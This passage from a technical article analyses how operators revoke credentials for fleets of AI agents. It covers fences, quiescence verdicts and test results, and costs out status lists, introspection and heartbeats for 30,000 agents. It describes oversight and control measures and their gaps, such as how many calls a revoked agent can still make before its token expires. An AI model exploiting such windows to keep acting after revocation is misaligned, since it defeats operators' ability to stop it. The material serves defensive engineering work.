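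Each provider uses the order of entries in its own log to determine whether the request came before or after the fence, so the providers' clocks do not need to match. Heartbeat credentials, however, need clocks that agree to within a few seconds.

The list of messages is necessary because the coding agent's side could truthfully report that it had nothing left to do, and the test service that it had received nothing, while a message was still in transit between them. Comparing totals would not be safe either, because they would match if the network lost one message and delivered another twice. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier.

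The test service keeps working for the release manager throughout. It may start the ten machines if the release manager's grant alone allows exactly that operation, but the issuer has to give new approval and replace the old authority in a single step. If the operation needed approval from both the developer and the release manager, it cannot continue.

The verifier has three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When the verifier gives it | In the example |
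|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is up, every message has a recorded end, and every effect accepted before a fence has a receipt | The cloud provider rejects the request at 10:25:06 |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows something still live | The message is still waiting in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The cloud provider has not reported |

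If there is evidence of live work and other evidence is missing, the verdict is "not quiescent". Without new evidence, neither negative verdict changes to "quiescent", however long the operator waits. This keeps the operator from treating a lack of response as a successful revocation, but a single provider that stays offline can permanently prevent a "quiescent" verdict.

### What the tests covered

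Zhu and Wang checked the procedure with 17 test cases on a local ledger. In the most useful ones, a worker process had already scheduled an effect when the test intervened. Cancellation alone did not prevent the effect in either of two cases, although the worker acknowledged the cancellation first. A cut without a fence did not prevent it either, because a cut only stops the issuer from granting anything new. A cut with a fence blocked the effect in both cases, and also after a restart and when a second process was working from outdated information.

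All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. It also rejected all 44 altered versions of the records, even though their hashes had been recomputed to match the changes.

The evaluation included no real queue, cloud provider or agent protocol, so the results support the logic of the procedure but don't show that providers can supply the fences and reports it needs. The proof also assumes that nobody can hand over new work under the old grant after the cut. An agent with a self-contained token can normally put a message in a queue without contacting the issuer, so a company would probably have to send all such handovers through a system that records them.

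### Providers that expose no evidence

Some outside services offer no list of unfinished work, no fence, no reliable expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can determine whether such a service still has work pending. For example, the service might have nothing left to do for the coding agent, or it might hold a delayed webhook call that will go out at midnight. If the operator observes the same thing in both cases, a verifier that returns "quiescent" is wrong in the second, and one that never returns it fails to recognize the first. The correct verdict is "indeterminate" until the service provides more evidence.

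An operator can limit in advance the work that agents may leave pending when their credentials are revoked. If a service cannot list and cancel scheduled jobs, the gateway can refuse to let agents create them there. If the jobs are necessary, the service can call back through the company's gateway before each action, so that the gateway rechecks the agent's authority. Neither measure helps if a service has already accepted an order and will ship it tomorrow. The operator then has to ask the provider to cancel it.

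## Worked example: revocation for 30,000 concurrent agents

The library job had 51 agents, and a large company may run hundreds of such jobs at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, includes figures on how the maker of the Claude models oversees its own agents. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The example below borrows that number and assumes the rest:

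| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 30,000 | Anthropic's figure |
| Mean life of an agent | 20 minutes | Assumption |
| Tool calls | One per agent every 5 seconds | Assumption |
| Verifiers | 1,000 | Assumption |
| Share of tokens revoked | 1 per cent | Assumption |

### Churn, and a check on the assumptions

If the number of running agents stays steady, new agents start as fast as old ones finish. Dividing the 30,000 running agents by their mean lifetime of 1,200 seconds gives 25 new agents a second, 90,000 an hour and 2.16 million a day. Together the agents make 6,000 calls a second, about six for each verifier.

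Anthropic reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 373 a second. That is one decision per agent every 80 seconds. If a decision is roughly a tool call, the assumed rate is 16 times too high by this estimate, though the higher rate leaves room for peaks.

The assumed agent lifetime may be too long. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that an offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share flagged at one or two in 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each came from a separate agent on this platform, with 30,000 running at once, the agents lived for three to six minutes on average. The monitor may cover other platforms too, and one agent may leave several transcripts, so the real lifetime is probably longer.

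One per cent is almost certainly a high revocation rate. Anthropic blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 690 a day. Even if every block led to a revocation, the revocations would amount to 0.03 per cent of 2.16 million tokens.

### The load of each mechanism

With five-minute tokens, each agent uses four in its 20 minutes. On average, 25 agents start each second, so the issuer signs 4 × 25 = 100 tokens a second, the same as 30,000 / 300. If agents renew halfway through each token's lifetime, the rate doubles to 200.

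For one-hour tokens, the same division gives 8.3 renewals a second, which understates the load on the issuer. An agent that finishes after 20 minutes never renews its token, but the issuer still has to sign a first token for each of the 25 agents that start every second. For this fleet, any token lifetime longer than the task puts about the same load on the issuer.

Introspection on every call means 6,000 requests a second. Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 a second at the peak of its OCSP service, so the load is manageable. Caching the answers reduces it substantially only if each agent's calls keep reaching the same verifier. With a 60-second cache, an agent that makes all its calls through one gateway causes one request a minute instead of 12, and the total falls to 500 a second. If each agent's calls are spread at random over all 1,000 verifiers, almost no call finds a cached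 answer, and the total stays above 5,900.

Suppose each agent has one token at a time and the issuer keeps a whole day's tokens on one status list. Based on the sizes Looker and colleagues give, a list of 2.16 million tokens with 1 per cent revoked takes up about 30 KB. If all 1,000 verifiers fetch the list every minute, the host sends 1,000 × 30 / 60 = 500 KB a second. Text encoding raises that to nearly 900 KB a second unless the host compresses the response.

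The volume of pushed notices depends on the number of revocations. Revoking one per cent of 2.16 million means 21,600 revocations a day, or one every four seconds. Sending each to 1,000 verifiers takes 250 messages a second, and testing every stream once a minute adds about 33.

With heartbeats, each agent receives a 168-byte message from its parent every 10 seconds, so 30,000 agents receive 504 KB a second. That traffic passes between agents and does not reach the issuer. Agents also attach heartbeat data to their calls, which Deochake does not count. An interval number and two signatures take 136 bytes, which adds 816 KB a second at 6,000 calls a second. A company's network could carry both. The extra exchange in which the verifier sends a random number may matter more, because it delays every call.

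### Load, exposure and outages compared

The exposure windows below leave out clock error, and the status list row assumes that the issuer publishes a new list at each revocation. The call counts assume that the agent makes calls at its usual rate, but a thief could make them at a different rate.

| Mechanism | Load | Exposure window | Calls after revocation | During an issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
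| One-hour tokens, expiry only | 25 signatures a second | 1 hour | 720 | Running agents finish their work |
| Five-minute tokens, expiry only | 100 to 200 signatures a second | 5 minutes | 60 | Agents that renew halfway begin to stop after 2.5 minutes, and all stop within 5 |
| Introspection on every call | 6,000 requests a second | Usually under a second | At most 1 | Verifiers that fail closed refuse every call at once |
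| Introspection, 60-second cache | 500 to 5,900 requests a second | 1 minute | 12 | The same, within a minute |
| Status list fetched every minute | 500 KB a second | 1 minute | 12 | Verifiers use their last copy until it expires |
| Pushed notices | About 280 messages a second | Seconds, if the notice arrives | About 1 | Verifiers learn of no new revocations |
| Heartbeats every 10 seconds | 504 KB a second between agents, plus data on each call | 40 seconds after the parent stops | 8 | Running agents carry on |

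The last column makes the mechanisms that let running agents continue look better than they are. Whatever the verifiers do, a stopped issuer cannot sign first tokens for the 25 agents that should start every second. Twenty minutes into an outage, most of the agents that were running at the start have finished, and nothing has replaced them. A one-hour token therefore protects this fleet from an outage only slightly better than a 25-minute token does. Heartbeats have the same limit if the issuer signs every sub-agent's token, as it does in Deochake's OAuth version.

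### The cost of failing closed

An issuer that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for 0.1 per cent of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. If verifiers introspect every call and fail closed, they refuse about 15.6 million calls in that time.

The number of agents disrupted depends on whether the failures happen all at once or are spread out. A single 43-minute outage affects the 30,000 agents running when it starts and the 65,000 that would have started during it, a total of 95,000, or 0.15 per cent of the month's 65 million agents. If the same 0.1 per cent of checks failed at random moments instead, about a fifth of agents would meet at least one refusal, because each agent in this fleet makes 240 checks and would pass them all only 79 per cent of the time. An agent that made 20 checks would pass them all 98 per cent of the time.

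Scattered failures are easier to handle than a 43-minute outage, because an agent can retry and two independent failures in a row happen once in a million checks. Retries during the outage would fail too.

The 98 per cent figure is more worrying for an agent whose task needs 20 separate issuers to be available at once. If each were available 99.9 per cent of the time, at least one would be down for about 2 per cent of the month, or 14 hours.

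A cache covers a whole outage only if its entries stay valid for longer than the outage lasts. Suppose the 43 minutes come as ten outages of just over four minutes each. A 60-second introspection cache covers at most one minute of each, leaving at least 33 minutes of refusals. A status list that stays valid for an hour after the issuer signs it covers all ten outages, and would also cover a single 43-minute outage if the verifier had fetched a fresh copy just before it.

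But a verifier working from an old list misses new revocations. At the assumed rate of 15 a minute, the operator would want to revoke about 650 tokens during a 43-minute outage, and verifiers would accept each of those until it expired. Failing closed would stop these 650 agents and the 95,000 others. It is justified if one revoked agent would do more harm than stopping about 146 honest ones. At the rate implied by Anthropic's blocked decisions, only about 20 revocations would fall in the outage, and the threshold rises to about 4,600 honest agents.

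In the earlier example of a shared key, a theft did 100 times as much harm as wrongly stopping an agent. At that ratio, refusing every call would be a mistake at either rate. The calculation changes if honest agents can wait and then carry on, since they lose time but not work. It changes much more if the operator does it separately for each kind of call, because a revoked agent that can still move money does far more damage than one that can still read a manual.

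Heartbeats also fail closed. With 1 per cent of heartbeats lost, Deochake's simulation rejected 0.01 per cent of legitimate attempts. Over this fleet's 518 million calls a day, that is about 52,000 refusals. Agents have to retry after these refusals, and monitoring tools should not flag them as an attack.

### Changing one assumption at a time

One assumption changes in each row of the table. The signature column is for five-minute tokens that agents renew just before they expire, and the list column is for a single list that holds the whole day's tokens.

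| Change | Signatures a second | Online checks a second | Status list traffic | Heartbeat traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6,000 | 500 KB/s | 504 KB/s |
| Agents live 5 minutes | 100 | 6,000 | 2 MB/s | 504 KB/s |
| One call every 80 seconds | 100 | 375 | 500 KB/s | 504 KB/s |
| 10,000 verifiers | 100 | 6,000 | 5 MB/s | 504 KB/s |
| 0.03 per cent revoked | 100 | 6,000 | About 35 KB/s | 504 KB/s |
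| Issuer revokes every finished agent's token | 100 | 6,000 | Up to 4.4 MB/s | 504 KB/s |
| 300,000 agents | 1,000 | 60,000 | 5 MB/s | 5 MB/s |

The load that online checks put on the issuer grows with the number of calls, which is the quantity an agent's owner can predict least. A faster model would increase that load even if the number of agents stayed the same.

Revoking the token of every finished agent makes the status list compress poorly. If the issuer assigns positions at random, about half of them hold a 1 by midday, and the compressed list grows from 30 KB to about 264 KB. A token that expires soon after the task doesn't need to be revoked when the agent finishes.

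Most of the list traffic comes from keeping a day's tokens on one list. If the issuer starts a new list every hour and gives every token a lifetime under an hour, a verifier needs at most two lists at once. Together the two lists cover 180,000 tokens and take about 2.5 KB with 1 per cent of tokens revoked, so 1,000 verifiers draw about 42 KB a second. That excludes the signature and other fixed parts of each list, which are no longer negligible at this size.

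### When a credential needs a list entry

A status list entry does not reliably protect a five-minute token if verifiers may take 15 minutes to learn of a revocation, as with the list in the earlier example.

Adding a revoked five-minute token to a list fetched every minute shortens the window only a little. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the token has 2.5 minutes left on average, and the list saves about two of them, or 24 calls. For a 25-minute token, the list saves about 12 minutes, or 144 calls. The CA/Browser Forum made a similar distinction by lifetime when it exempted certificates of seven days or less from revocation, but an agent can do far more in seven days than the holder of a stolen website key usually can, so a company should set its own limit in minutes.

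A standing grant is different. Suppose 2,000 developers have each authorised a coding agent for 30 days. On average, a revoked grant has 15 days left, and the systems that rely on it must be told it was revoked. If the agent presents the grant only to the issuer, as with a refresh token, the issuer's own records are enough. If verifiers accept the 30-day credential directly, it needs a published revocation entry.

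At one bit each, the entries for the 2,000 grants take 250 bytes before compression. If every short-lived token also had the extra field for the position of the grant above it, verifiers could stop all of one developer's agents within a minute by reading that small list, and the issuer would not need to list the 2.16 million tokens. Stopping sub-agent 17 while its siblings keep running would still require its token to have its own entry or a very short life.

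### Matching the mechanism to the risk

For low-risk reads, such as fetching documentation or files the agent is already working on, a 25-minute token and a status list fetched every minute fit this fleet best. Verifiers check both locally. The issuer signs 25 tokens a second, or perhaps 35, because agents run for 20 minutes on average and some will outlast their first token. The exposure window is about a minute in normal use. If the issuer fails, verifiers keep using the last list they fetched, and a revoked agent can make at most 300 more reads before its token expires.

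A company whose gateways cannot read status lists could use five-minute tokens instead. A revoked agent could then make 60 reads before its token expired, but a five-minute outage of the token issuer would stop the whole fleet. That seems a lot to risk to protect documentation.

Payments and changes to production systems justify checking every call with the issuer, without caching, and refusing the call if the issuer does not answer. If they make up one call in 100, the issuer receives only 60 of these requests a second. When one issuer signed every token in the delegation chain, it can check the whole chain in its records before it replies, so revoking the coding agent also stops payments by its sub-agents. The added delay is probably tolerable. Anthropic already screens every action before its agents carry it out, and Mint reports that this usually takes seconds, compared with milliseconds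 for a token check.

The token should also limit the number and size of payments, because a hijacked agent passes every check until somebody notices. For production changes, the system that makes the change should repeat the check just before it takes effect. This second check stopped all 30 late writes in the Kubernetes trials.

With 99.9 per cent availability, payments would still stop for 43 minutes a month. A second server that fails independently would cut that to under three seconds, but two servers that read the same database or run the same faulty update will usually fail together. A delayed payment also needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, or the agent may pay twice.
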